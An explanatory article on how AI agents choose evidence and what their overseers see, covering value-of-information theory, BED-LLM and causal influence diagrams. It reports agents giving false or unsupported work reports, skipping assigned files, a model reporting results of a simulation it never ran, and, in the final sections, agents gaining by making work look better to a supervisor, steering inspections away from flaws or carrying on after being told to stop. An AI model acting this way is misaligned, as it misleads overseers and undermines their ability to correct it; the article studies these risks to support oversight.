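# How AI agents choose what to learn and what their overseers see

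## Choosing what to look at and what to show

An AI agent is a computer system, now usually a language model with access to other software, that works towards a goal by choosing its own next steps. A coding agent fixing a bug decides which files to open, which tests to run and when to stop looking. These decisions determine what the agent knows when it acts. They also determine much of what its supervisors know, because people rarely follow every step and tend to rely on the agent's final summary. The theory for judging such decisions comes mostly from decision analysis and game theory, which economists and statisticians developed with people in mind before AI agents existed.

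### Agents, tools and observations

No definition of "agent" is generally accepted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses a narrower definition, which requires the model to decide for itself how to reach the user's goal instead of following a fixed script. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree: a system has more of it the more directly it acts in the world, the more distant its goals are, and the less humans intervene. The narrower definition is the useful one here because it excludes programs that have tools but never choose their evidence, such as one that runs the same five checks every night.

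*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an early design for language-model agents, sets out the basic loop. At each step *t*, the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ from its environment and takes an action *a*ₜ. It chooses the action based on its context, *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), which is everything it has seen and done so far. The model can also write "thoughts", which join the context and can guide later actions, but don't affect the environment and so return no observation. An agent can therefore reason at length about what a file probably contains and still know only what its training and earlier observations suggest about it.

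An agent observes anything outside the conversation through tools. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside systems, a tool is a function that the model can call, for example to look something up in a database or run a computation. Each use of a tool is a tool call, and a query is a tool call that the agent makes to learn something, such as searching, opening a file, or running a test or an experiment. The standard treats tools as "model-controlled", so the model decides when to call them. It also recommends that a human be able to refuse a call and that software log tool use for audit.

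The wording of an agent's queries can greatly affect what it finds. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave an agent 540 questions, each with one scientific paper as its answer. When the instructions told the agent to search with the full text of the question, the right paper appeared in its search results for 207 questions, compared with 476 when it used short keyword queries. Yet the agent answered only 133 questions correctly with keywords, compared with 96 with full questions. By far the most common failure in the keyword runs, on 277 questions, was that the right paper appeared in the results but the agent never searched inside it.

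Li and Zhao call the appearance of a paper in a results list "exposure" and an attempt to find evidence within it "inspection". The distinction is useful for any agent that searches. More inspection does not always improve results. When the researchers forced the agent to look inside a paper before it searched again or answered, it made 27.4% more inspection attempts but reached the right paper on only 199 questions, up from 191, and its accuracy did not change. They had added the target papers to the search index, so exposure is probably rarer in ordinary use than these figures suggest.

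### The overseer, the record and the report

An overseer is a person or system that can approve, correct or stop the agent but sees only part of what it does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening. It argues that to intervene, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough control to take it. An agent can weaken that understanding merely through what it shows, even while leaving the overseer's control intact.

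Overseers tend to watch hard tasks less closely than easy ones. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, but users can step in only if they notice a problem as it happens, and they usually won't notice that the agent never opened a file.

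After the agent has done its work, the overseer can consult the record and the report. The record is the log of the agent's tool calls, their results, and the messages it sent. The report is the agent's own account of its work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, observe that the report often becomes "the primary account of what was changed and established". They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the 435 reports they sampled.

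Records also have gaps. Chan and colleagues define activity logs as records of "certain inputs and outputs", and what they include varies. The company that runs an agent can in principle log everything, while the provider of an outside tool sees only the requests that reach its own service, and either may keep little because of cost or privacy. Agents also hand parts of a task to other models, called subagents, whose logs may be stored elsewhere.

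Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had to collect these scattered logs before they could tell which files an agent had read. Their rule, which is a good one to borrow, counts content as read only when it enters the agent's context through a tool call. A filename in a directory listing does not qualify. A file counted as "touched" if the agent saw even one line found nowhere else in the collection. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one assigned file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

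### Two choices, often one action

An agent's decisions about information are thus of two sorts. It chooses what it will observe itself, and it chooses, or at least influences, what the overseer will observe. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) puts both into one mathematical model. A human H and an AI assistant A each receive private observations of a world that neither need see in full, a situation known as partial observability. The probability of a given pair of observations is

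*O*(*o*ᴴ, *o*ᴬ | *s*′, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴬ),

where *s*′ is the state of the world after both have acted and *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴬ are their actions. The assistant's action *a*ᴬ appears in the formula for what the human sees. So two actions that leave the world in exactly the same state can leave the human with quite different views of it.

What an agent looks at can differ from what it shows its overseer. It may read a file and leave the contents out of its report, so that it knows something the overseer does not. It may also forward a file it never opened, which may leave the overseer better informed than the agent. Very often, though, one action determines both what the agent learns and what the overseer sees. An agent that never opens a file cannot use or report what is in it. Its report can still be entirely true, so a reviewer who looks only for lies or concealed findings will find nothing wrong. *Do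 Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) makes the same point about safety tests, most of which show the model the worrying fact and measure its reaction. A model can still "fail by never looking" even if it reacts well to every risk it knows about.

Such an agent can still say that it did not open the file. The overseer then still doesn't know what the file contains, but knows that it went unread and can open it. This is why Smyth and colleagues score reading and disclosure separately. An agent that reads only half the files and says so has done incomplete work but reported it honestly.

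### Beliefs and payoffs

Working out whether an agent should have looked takes some arithmetic. A prior belief is the probability a person or system gives to something before seeing the evidence, and an updated belief is the probability afterwards. Suppose a trader with an outdoor market stall puts the chance of rain at 30%, and dark clouds gather on the mornings of 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days. Out of 100 days, 24 will start with dark clouds and turn wet, and 14 will start with dark clouds and stay dry. A trader who sees dark clouds should therefore raise the estimate to 24 in 38, or about 63%.

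The expected payoff of an action is the sum of its payoffs in each possible case, each weighted by its probability. If opening the stall earns 200 on a dry day and loses 150 on a wet one, and the probability of a dry day is 0.7, the expected payoff of opening is 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 150 = 95 before the trader looks at the sky. If the trader sees dark clouds, it falls to about −21, and the trader should stay at home, where the payoff is 0.

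### Evidence that somebody selected

Whether selected evidence appears depends on someone's choice of what to look at, when to stop or what to pass on. News is an everyday example. Newspapers cover terror attacks, but, as Enke (2020) remarks in *What You See Is All There Is*, one rarely reads the headline "No terror attack in Afghanistan today". Readers who judge how dangerous a country is by counting the stories about it will overestimate the danger unless they also account for the days when no story ran.

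Many people make no such allowance, even when they know exactly how the selection works. Enke asked participants to estimate the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, but not all of those on the other side. Participants had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting, so they could have worked out roughly what was missing. A substantial fraction averaged only the numbers on the screen. Among those who followed a stable, identifiable method, 87% either fully corrected for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. A short reminder about the unseen numbers cut the error by about half, which suggests that many people had not thought of them. Overseers of AI agents have a harder job, since they usually don't know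 the agent's selection rule.

Taking a message at face value means ruling out whatever it contradicts and keeping the relative probabilities of everything else the same. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern give the condition for doing this safely, which is that the message must be equally likely in every state of the world it leaves open. Their example is an old puzzle. Two of three prisoners, *a*, *b* and *c*, are to die, and each is equally likely to be spared. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer says *b*. Taken at face value, this leaves *a* and *c* equally likely to be spared, so *a*'s chance of survival seems to rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

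But the jailer will not tell *a* his own fate. If *c* is the one spared, the jailer must name *b*. If *a* is the one spared, the jailer can name either man, and if he picks by tossing a coin, the answer "*b*" is only half as likely as when *c* is spared. After hearing "*b*", *a* should therefore still put his chance of being spared at 1/3. Suppose instead that the jailer avoids naming *c* whenever he can. If he names *c*, *a* can conclude that *b* is the one spared and that he will die. The jailer tells the truth in both cases, but what *a* can infer from his answer depends on the jailer's rule for answering, which Grünwald and Halpern call the protocol. An AI agent's protocol is its way of deciding what to query, when to stop and what to write down, and an overseer who sees only the findings has to guess the protocol.

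### An audit before a release

In one example, an agent must decide whether to ship a new version of some software. It may open an audit of the release before deciding. The release is sound with probability 0.8. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Release is sound (0.8) | Release is flawed (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | +100 | −300 |
| Do not ship | 0 | 0 |

A supervisor sees only the agent's report, not the record of its tool calls. If the report reads "The release is ready to ship," the supervisor cannot tell whether the agent opened the audit and found nothing wrong, never opened it and assumed the release was sound because most are, or read about a flaw there and left it out of the report.

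Researchers have tested real models on closely related problems. Tafveez had models choose between inspecting safety evidence and deploying at once, with payoffs of +100 for a success, −150 for a failure after launch and 0 for halting. Smyth and colleagues included a task about deciding whether to ship a payments service. The version here doesn't specify what the agent gives up by opening the audit or how reliable the audit is, and the right choice can depend on either.

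A reviewer of this agent should first ask what the audit is worth, since the agent does nothing wrong by skipping evidence that could not have changed the decision. The reviewer should then ask what the agent's task gives it reason to find out, and whether looking could itself do harm. If the agent is also learning its goal by asking people what they want, the reviewer should check whether its choice of questions can influence the answer. The next step is to ask whether the agent will open the audit or skip it and, if it runs its own tests, how far its choice of tests should lower confidence in the results. After that, the reviewer should ask whether the agent gains when the supervisor knows less, and therefore what the supervisor ought to see and who should make the final decision on shipping. The reviewer should compare the report with the record last, because it is hard to tell which omissions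 matter without the earlier answers.

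## Calculating what information is worth

An agent that skips the audit avoids the cost of reading it, but gives up the chance to act differently because of what it contains. The value of information puts a number on that chance: it is how much a decision maker's expected payoff rises if it can observe something before deciding. The decision analyst Ronald Howard gave the calculation its usual form in 1966. Write EU(*a*) for the expected payoff of action *a* on present beliefs, and EU(*a* | *e*) for its expected payoff after the decision maker has seen result *e* and updated. Then

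VOI = Σₑ *P*(*e*) · maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*) − maxₐ EU(*a*).

The last term is the payoff from taking the best action now. The sum before it is the payoff from looking first, which adds up the payoff of the best action for each possible result, weighted by the probability of that result. The decision maker can calculate both before looking, since the calculation uses only the probabilities of the results.

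### The audit, step by step

In the release example, shipping without opening the audit has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Holding the release back is worth 0, so an agent that cannot open the audit should ship. An agent that knew the truth would ship only sound releases, for an expected value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, so perfect knowledge is worth 80 − 20 = 60.

No audit, however thorough, can be worth more than that. Avriel and Williams (1970) likewise argue that the expected value of perfect information is the most anyone should spend on a survey or other investigation. This limit is a convenient first check because the agent can calculate it without knowing anything about the audit. If the delay and computing time needed to open the audit would outweigh a gain of 60, the agent is right to skip it.

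Real audits make mistakes. Suppose this one flags 80% of flawed releases and 10% of sound ones.

| Audit result | Probability | Chance the release is sound | Expected payoff from shipping | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.76 ≈ 95% | about +79 | Ship |
| Flag | 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24 | 0.08 / 0.24 ≈ 33% | about −167 | Do not ship |

An agent that reads the audit and follows it can expect 0.76 × 79 + 0.24 × 0, or about 60. That is 40 more than the 20 from shipping without the audit. All of the gain comes from the cases the audit flags, because when the audit finds nothing, the agent does what it would have done anyway.

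The audit's value depends heavily on what the agent believed beforehand. Shipping is worthwhile only if the chance of soundness is above 75%. An agent that starts out more than 96% confident will still be above 75% after a flag, so it will ship whatever the result. An agent that starts below 40% won't reach 75% even after a clean result, so it won't ship either way.

| Chance of soundness before looking | Worth of perfect knowledge | Worth of the audit |
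|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 15 |
| 75% | 75 | 52.5 |
| 80% | 60 | 40 |
| 90% | 30 | 15 |
| 98% | 6 | 0 |

If an agent skipped the audit because it believed that 98% of releases are sound, it was correct, given that belief, to treat the audit as worthless. If the true figure is 80%, the agent gives up an average of 40 per release by skipping it. The mistake is then in the agent's prior belief, and a reviewer who checks only whether the agent weighed costs against benefits will miss it.

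### Why free information cannot lower the expected payoff

In each of these cases the audit is worth zero or more. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this always holds for a single decision maker who can look for free. Let *b* be the best action without looking. After any result *e*, the best action is at least as good as *b*, because *b* is still available:

maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ EU(*b* | *e*).

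Multiplying both sides by *P*(*e*) and adding up over all results turns the left side into the payoff from looking first. The right side becomes EU(*b*), the payoff from not looking, because the expected payoffs of *b* after each result average out to its expected payoff now. So looking first is at least as good as not looking. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the underlying mathematical fact, which is that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The two payoffs are equal only if one action is best after every result that could occur.

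Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, explains the theorem with a graph, which adapts easily to the release. The graph plots the payoff of the best action against the chance that the release is sound. The line is flat at 0 up to 75%, because the agent does not ship below that point, and then climbs in a straight line to 100. The audit moves the agent's estimate from 80% to either 33% or 95%. Because the line bends upwards between those two points, the average payoff after the audit, weighted by the chance of each result, is 60, compared with 20 at 80%. If both results had left the estimate on the same straight stretch of the line, the average would have stayed at 20 and the audit would have been worth nothing.

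The theorem concerns expected payoffs, so gathering information can still turn out badly in a particular case. In 8 of every 100 releases, the audit flags a sound version and the agent forgoes the 100 it would have earned without the audit. In another 16, the audit catches a flawed version and saves the agent 300. A reviewer who judges the agent by one of the 8 cases will wrongly conclude that it should not have used the audit.

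Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct relative to their evidence. Ayer was asking about evidence people already have, but Good replied that consulting stored evidence is itself an observation, so his proof about gathering new evidence covers it too. An AI agent with notes from an earlier session on disk therefore has no good reason to decide without them if opening them takes almost no time or compute. Others had reached similar results before Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

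Skyrms shows that the theorem also holds when the agent doesn't learn a definite fact, provided that it trusts its own future opinion. For example, an agent that skims a long error log may become only somewhat more suspicious of the release, without being able to name the line that caused the suspicion. Trusting its future opinion means that if the agent learned now that it would be 70% confident after reading the log, it would become 70% confident immediately.

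### Which of two sources is more informative

An agent often has to choose between sources, or between a source and a summary of it. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by adding noise or dropping detail, without knowing the true state. David Blackwell began his work on this ordering with *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He proved that the first signal is more informative in this sense exactly when every decision maker, whatever its payoffs and prior beliefs, can expect to do at least as well with it as with the second.

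A noisy copy is the simplest example. Suppose the agent reads a dashboard instead of the audit, and the dashboard copies the audit's verdict but randomly reverses it 20% of the time. The dashboard flags 68% of flawed releases and 26% of sound ones. An agent that follows it has an expected payoff of 40, so the dashboard adds 20, compared with 40 for the audit. If the dashboard reversed 40% of verdicts, it would add nothing, although it would still be slightly more likely to flag a flawed release than a sound one. Neither dashboard could be worth more than the audit, whatever the payoffs, because anyone with the audit could reproduce the dashboard's errors by reversing verdicts at random.

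Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked this way. Suppose a stricter audit flags 95% of flawed releases but also 40% of sound ones. With the payoffs above, it adds only 25, because it blocks so many sound releases. If shipping a flawed release loses 3,000 instead of 300, the agent should not ship without an audit. The original audit is then worth nothing, because a release that passes it still has a 5% chance of being flawed, which is too high to justify shipping. The stricter audit cuts that chance to about 2%, which makes shipping worthwhile, and adds 18. Which audit is better therefore depends on how much the agent loses by shipping a flawed release. An overseer who replaces a full source with a filtered version can be sure of losing nothing only if the filter removes only information that no decision needs.

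### Information without a payoff

Payoffs are often hard to state, especially when a finding might serve many later decisions. Statisticians then commonly use a measure that Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, expected information gain. It is the average fall in uncertainty about a quantity that a query or experiment will bring, whether or not it changes a decision. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a quantity *θ* with possible values of probability *p*ᵢ,

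H(*θ*) = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

which comes out in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and something already certain has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of a query *x* with possible answers *y* is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

EIG(*x*) = H(*θ*) − Σᵧ *P*(*y*) H(*θ* | *y*).

Information gain and decision value can differ a lot. Suppose the agent can check whether the release's build number is odd or even, and thinks the two equally likely. The answer would give it 1 bit of information but be worth 0, because the agent will make the same decision either way. Learning whether the release is sound would give it only 0.72 bits, because it is already fairly confident of the answer, but would be worth 60. An agent that chose the query with the most information gain would check the build number.

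Measuring gain only about the quantity that matters, here the soundness of the release, avoids that mistake and gives the build number a score of 0. But the measure can still rank audits wrongly. The original audit yields about 0.28 bits about soundness and the stricter one about 0.17, yet when a flaw costs 3,000, the original audit is worthless and the stricter one is not. This can happen because entropy treats all errors alike, while the agent's payoffs may make one kind of error thirty times as bad as another.

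When Blackwell's ordering applies, the two measures never rank two sources in opposite orders, though they may rate them equal. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a set of lecture notes, gives the general result that the more informative experiment lowers expected uncertainty at least as much on every concave measure, including entropy. A noisy copy therefore never carries more bits than the original. Outside such cases, an agent that maximises information gain is pursuing a proxy for what its user wants, and the quality of that proxy depends on the task.

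### Choosing one query after another

Most agents make many queries and can use each answer to choose the next query. The standard method is sequential Bayesian experimental design. The agent scores the available queries using its current beliefs, makes the one with the highest score, updates its beliefs on the answer and repeats. The score is usually expected information gain. It can also be the value of information, which lets the agent stop when no remaining query is worth the resources it would use.

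Suppose a second audit of the release is available, with the same error rates as the first and errors independent of it. If the first audit raised a flag, the second is worth nothing, because even a clean result would leave the chance that the release is sound at about 69%, which is too low to ship. If the first audit was clean, the second is worth about 3. If the second audit costs 5, the agent is right to stop after one, though stopping may look careless.

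Scoring one query at a time can also make an agent stop too early. Suppose a release fails only if its client and server use different message formats, and each is equally likely to use the old or the new one. Checking either one alone leaves the chance of failure at 50%, so each check scores 0 bits and has no decision value by itself, but both together show whether the release will fail. An agent that looks only one step ahead would run neither check. Planning several queries ahead solves this, but the number of possible sequences of questions and answers grows so quickly that designers usually still score one query at a time.

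### How BED-LLM chooses questions

Language models know a great deal about the world but have often been poor at deciding what to ask next. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built a system around an ordinary language model to make it choose questions by expected information gain. In the game of 20 Questions, where a player must identify a hidden animal, person or thing, each turn goes as follows:

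1. The model lists possible answers. The system discards those that conflict with earlier replies and treats the rest as equally likely.
2. The model proposes a varied set of questions.
3. For each question and each possible answer on the list, the model estimates the probability of a "yes". The system uses these estimates to calculate the information gain.
4. The system asks the question with the highest gain and adds the reply to the history.

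Step 3 uses an equivalent formula, the uncertainty about the reply minus the uncertainty about it that would remain if the hidden answer were known. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which the player knows the target is a man born in the 20th century. The numbers are for illustration.

| Question | Uncertainty about the reply | Uncertainty if the person were known | Information gain |
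|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The reply to the question about metal is hard to predict, but it would be almost as hard to predict if the player knew who the person was. Without the subtraction, the question would look more promising than it is. Several earlier systems assumed that the hidden answer fixes the reply, so they in effect used only the first column.

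Choudhury and colleagues tested the method with six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. A second language model that knew the target answered the questions. BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with prompting the model to ask a good question, and never lowered it. GPT-4o went from 45% to 93% on animals, and Mistral Large from 19% to 91% on celebrities. The small Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 10% to 26% on things, so the method helps less when the model can't supply good candidates or judge them well.

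The researchers removed parts of the system and found that much of the benefit came from keeping beliefs consistent with the evidence. Without the step that discards contradicted answers, GPT-4o's success on animals fell from 93% to 25%, worse than with plain prompting. In one example, GPT-4o-mini still listed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis as possible answers after being told that the target was male. GPT-4o scored 70% when it received the same candidate questions but had to judge for itself which was most informative.

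In a second test, the system asked a simulated user five multiple-choice questions to learn their taste in films, then recommended ten. Across 200 user profiles, its recommendations received higher ratings than those from plain prompting, though by a smaller margin than in 20 Questions. The advantage was clearest when the model asking and the model answering belonged to different families. This gives some reason to expect the advantage to carry over to human users, although other language models supplied both the answers and the ratings in this test.

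### Language models as experimenters in 2026

BED-LLM is slow because it recalculates everything at every turn. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to ask informative questions directly. They rewarded each question for its information gain and for leading to a correct guess soon afterwards. The second reward was necessary because information gain doesn't measure whether the search succeeds. In early trials the models rarely made a specific guess, so training began with only the reward for correct guesses.

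The training more than doubled the 20 Questions success rate of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on types of target it had not trained on. The trained models also ran 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. A larger, 14-billion-parameter version improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The skill transferred weakly to MediQ, a test in which a model playing a doctor must question a patient before answering. The small model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and its rate of confident wrong answers fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The larger model's accuracy barely changed, and its confident errors increased slightly.

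Newer models may need less help. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models' beliefs with exact Bayesian calculations in 20 Questions and in ProteinWorld, an invented laboratory where a model must identify one of eight fictional proteins by choosing among six experiments. Without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, all five models violated Bayes' rule. The final probability they gave the correct answer was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal experimenter's. With reasoning switched on, most of the gap closed, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal in the simpler version of ProteinWorld.

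In a harder version, the probabilities have no exact formula and require simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it described a simulation it had not run and reported made-up results. In one case it gave a protein a probability of 85% when the correct figure was 26%. Once it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and matched the ideal experimenter. An agent's ability to judge what evidence is worth therefore depends partly on its tools. An overseer can check the agent's tool calls to see whether it ran the calculations it reported.

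Filbry and colleagues also rebuilt BED-LLM and ran it with three recent reasoning models. BED-LLM no longer consistently beat a plain prompt, though the prompt asked the model to carry out the same procedure internally by listing candidates, proposing questions and estimating the gain from each. Modern models therefore still benefit from the theory, or at least can follow it, but may no longer need software to do the calculation for them.

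An agent may not have one consistent set of beliefs. When the researchers asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the cases for nearly every model and type of test. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 in 2026, but a 90% chance that it would close below $140. When asked within one conversation, Gemini contradicted itself in only 10% of cases. An agent's subagents could therefore value the same audit differently, even with the same evidence.

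All these experiments also make the choice of evidence unusually easy. Asking a question uses only a turn, the replies are mostly reliable, and success means identifying the hidden target, so a question's information gain is nearly the same as its decision value. The experiments test whether a model can find out what it sets out to learn, but not whether it would open an audit that might stop it from finishing its task.

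### What the theorem takes for granted

Schwarz calls the unqualified claim that an informed decision is always at least as good as an uninformed one "clearly false". Good's proof requires that the agent update correctly on whatever it sees, then choose the best action, and know in advance that it will do both. An agent that cancels a release whenever an audit contains even a trivial criticism may do worse than one that never looks. If every audit contains such a criticism, the first agent always cancels and earns 0, while an agent that ships without looking earns 20. The 2026 results suggest that strong models with reasoning and suitable tools come close to meeting the proof's requirements on well-defined problems, and that models without them often do not.

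The theorem also depends on five conditions about the agent's situation and the way it makes decisions.

- Looking is free: if opening an audit worth 40 delays the launch at a cost of 50, the agent ends up 10 worse off by opening it.
- Looking changes nothing except the agent's beliefs: in a film scene that Skyrms recounts, a man makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it, and so has no match when he needs one.
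- There is only one decision maker: if others know that the agent has looked, they may change their own behaviour in ways that leave it worse off than if it had stayed ignorant.
- The agent's goals are fixed: if an observation changes what the agent is trying to achieve, its later choices may be good by its new goals and bad by its present ones.
- The agent ranks actions by their expected payoff, with probabilities that do not depend on which action it takes: an agent that instead prefers whichever action would be the best news may refuse free information, because choosing to look can itself be bad news.

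## Working out from its task what an agent wants to know

Calculating the value of information requires probabilities and payoffs, and a reviewer often has neither. But the reviewer usually knows roughly what affects what, for example that flaws in a release affect the audit result and that the supervisor's opinion may decide whether the agent succeeds. This is often enough to tell which observations could be valuable to the agent and which are worthless whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Here, saying that an agent "wants" to know something means only that observing it could raise the agent's expected payoff, and implies nothing about feelings.

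### Drawing the agent's task

A causal influence diagram is a graph of decisions, chance events and payoffs whose arrows show what causes what and what the agent knows when it decides. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how a system that maximises a given payoff will behave.

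A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, a payoff node for what it tries to maximise, and a chance node for anything else that can vary. An arrow into a chance or payoff node marks a direct cause. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. The arrows cannot form a loop.

Suppose the agent in the release example has a day to work on the software before a supervisor decides whether to approve it. The supervisor will read the agent's report and inspect some of the release. The agent's payoff depends on whether the supervisor approves.

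| Node | Kind | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the original release | Chance | – |
| Audit result | Chance | Flaws |
| Supervisor's checklist | Chance | – |
| Agent's work (what it fixes and reports) | Decision | Audit result |
| Quality of the finished release | Chance | Flaws, agent's work |
| Supervisor's view of the release | Chance | Quality, checklist, agent's work |
| Payoff | Payoff | Supervisor's view |

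The arrow from the audit result to the agent's work means the agent has read the audit. No arrow runs from the checklist to the agent's work, because the agent doesn't know which parts the supervisor will inspect.

### Which variables carry information about which

Whether one variable carries information about another depends on the paths between them and on what the agent already knows. The rule for checking this is called d-separation. Paths can run with or against the arrows, and each node in the middle of a path leaves it open or closes it:

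- In a chain, A → B → C, the path is open until the agent knows B. If a dashboard merely copies the audit, an agent that has read the audit learns nothing more about the flaws from the dashboard.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, the path is also open until the agent knows B. Two audits tend to agree because both depend on the same flaws, but an agent that already knows the flaws can't predict the second audit any better by reading the first.
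- In a collider, A → B ← C, the path is closed until the agent knows B or something that B affects. A supervisor's strictness has nothing to do with the quality of a release, but both affect whether the supervisor rejects it. After a rejection, learning that this supervisor rejects almost everything makes a flaw less likely.

A path is closed if any node on it is closed. If every path between two variables is closed, the variables are d-separated, and learning the value of one adds nothing to what the agent knows about the other.

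### The test for value of information

The test applies to any variable *X* that the agent's decision does not affect. Add an arrow from *X* to the decision, if there isn't one already. Treat the decision and everything else the agent observes as known. Then look for an open path between *X* and a payoff that the decision can affect. In symbols, *X* passes the test if

*X* ⊥̸ **U**ᴰ | (**Pa**ᴰ ∪ {*D*}) \ {*X*},

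where *D* is the decision, **Pa**ᴰ is the set of variables the agent observes, **U**ᴰ is the set of payoffs that the decision can affect, and ⊥̸ means "is not d-separated from".

Earlier researchers had proved that the test is sound, which means that if *X* fails, observing it is worth nothing to the agent, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof that the test is also complete for a single decision. If *X* passes, observing it is worth something for at least one set of probabilities and payoffs, so no test that uses only the arrows can rule out more.

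They prove completeness by constructing such a case. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes the simplest version, in which *X* is a coin toss and the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up. Seeing the coin raises the agent's average earnings from 0.5 to 1, so it is worth 0.5. For longer paths, the proof copies the result of the toss from node to node.

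In the release diagram, the supervisor's checklist passes the test because of the path

checklist → supervisor's view → payoff.

The path is open because its middle node is part of a chain and the agent can't know the supervisor's view before doing the work. For example, suppose the release has two modules, each with a flaw, and the agent has time to fix only one. The supervisor will toss a coin to decide which module to inspect and will approve the release if that module works. Approval is worth 100 to the agent. Without the checklist, the agent has an even chance of fixing the right module, so it expects 50. With the checklist, it knows which module to fix and is sure of 100. The checklist is therefore worth 50 to the agent, even though the agent fixes one module either way and the release is no better.

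The flaws and the audit also pass the test, because both carry information about quality, which affects the supervisor's view. If the agent knew the flaws exactly, the audit would fail the test, because apart from the agent's own decision, only the flaws connect it to the payoff.

### Knowing, responding and changing

The agent could gain from knowing the checklist, but its work doesn't yet depend on the checklist because the agent can't see it. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has a response incentive if every optimal way of acting depends on it. We can check whether this is possible by removing the arrow into the decision from every observation that fails the value-of-information test, then looking for a path that follows the arrows forwards from the variable to the decision. The flaws have such a path, through the audit. The checklist would have one if the supervisor entered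 the planned inspections in a calendar that the agent could read.

Everitt and colleagues show that either incentive can exist without the other, using the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades with a model. In their diagram, an applicant's race affects which school they attended, and the school affects their grade. A model given the school would predict no better if it were also given race, because race adds no information about the grade once the school is known. Yet its predictions still respond to race through the school. If the university withholds the school from the model, the predictions stop responding to race, but adding race as an input could now improve them.

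Overseers often want an agent to have a response incentive, for instance on the corrections they give it. Carey and colleagues note that if a correction reaches the agent only through observations that are worthless to it, some optimal ways of acting ignore the correction. An agent that behaves optimally may therefore carry on after someone has told it to stop.

An agent may also gain from changing a variable, which Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. This incentive is possible exactly when the arrows lead from the decision, through the variable, to a payoff. The quality of the release and the supervisor's view are both on such paths, so the agent could gain by improving the release or by making it look better to the supervisor than it is.

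No such path runs through the checklist, because nothing the agent does in this diagram affects it. The checklist still has what Everitt and colleagues call value of control, meaning that the agent would benefit from making it easier if it could. The earlier *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) warns against ignoring value of control, since a diagram only approximates reality and the agent may find a way to influence something the designer thought was out of reach. For example, if the supervisor let the agent suggest which parts to inspect, the diagram would need an arrow from the agent's work to the checklist, and the agent could gain by steering the inspection away from the broken module.

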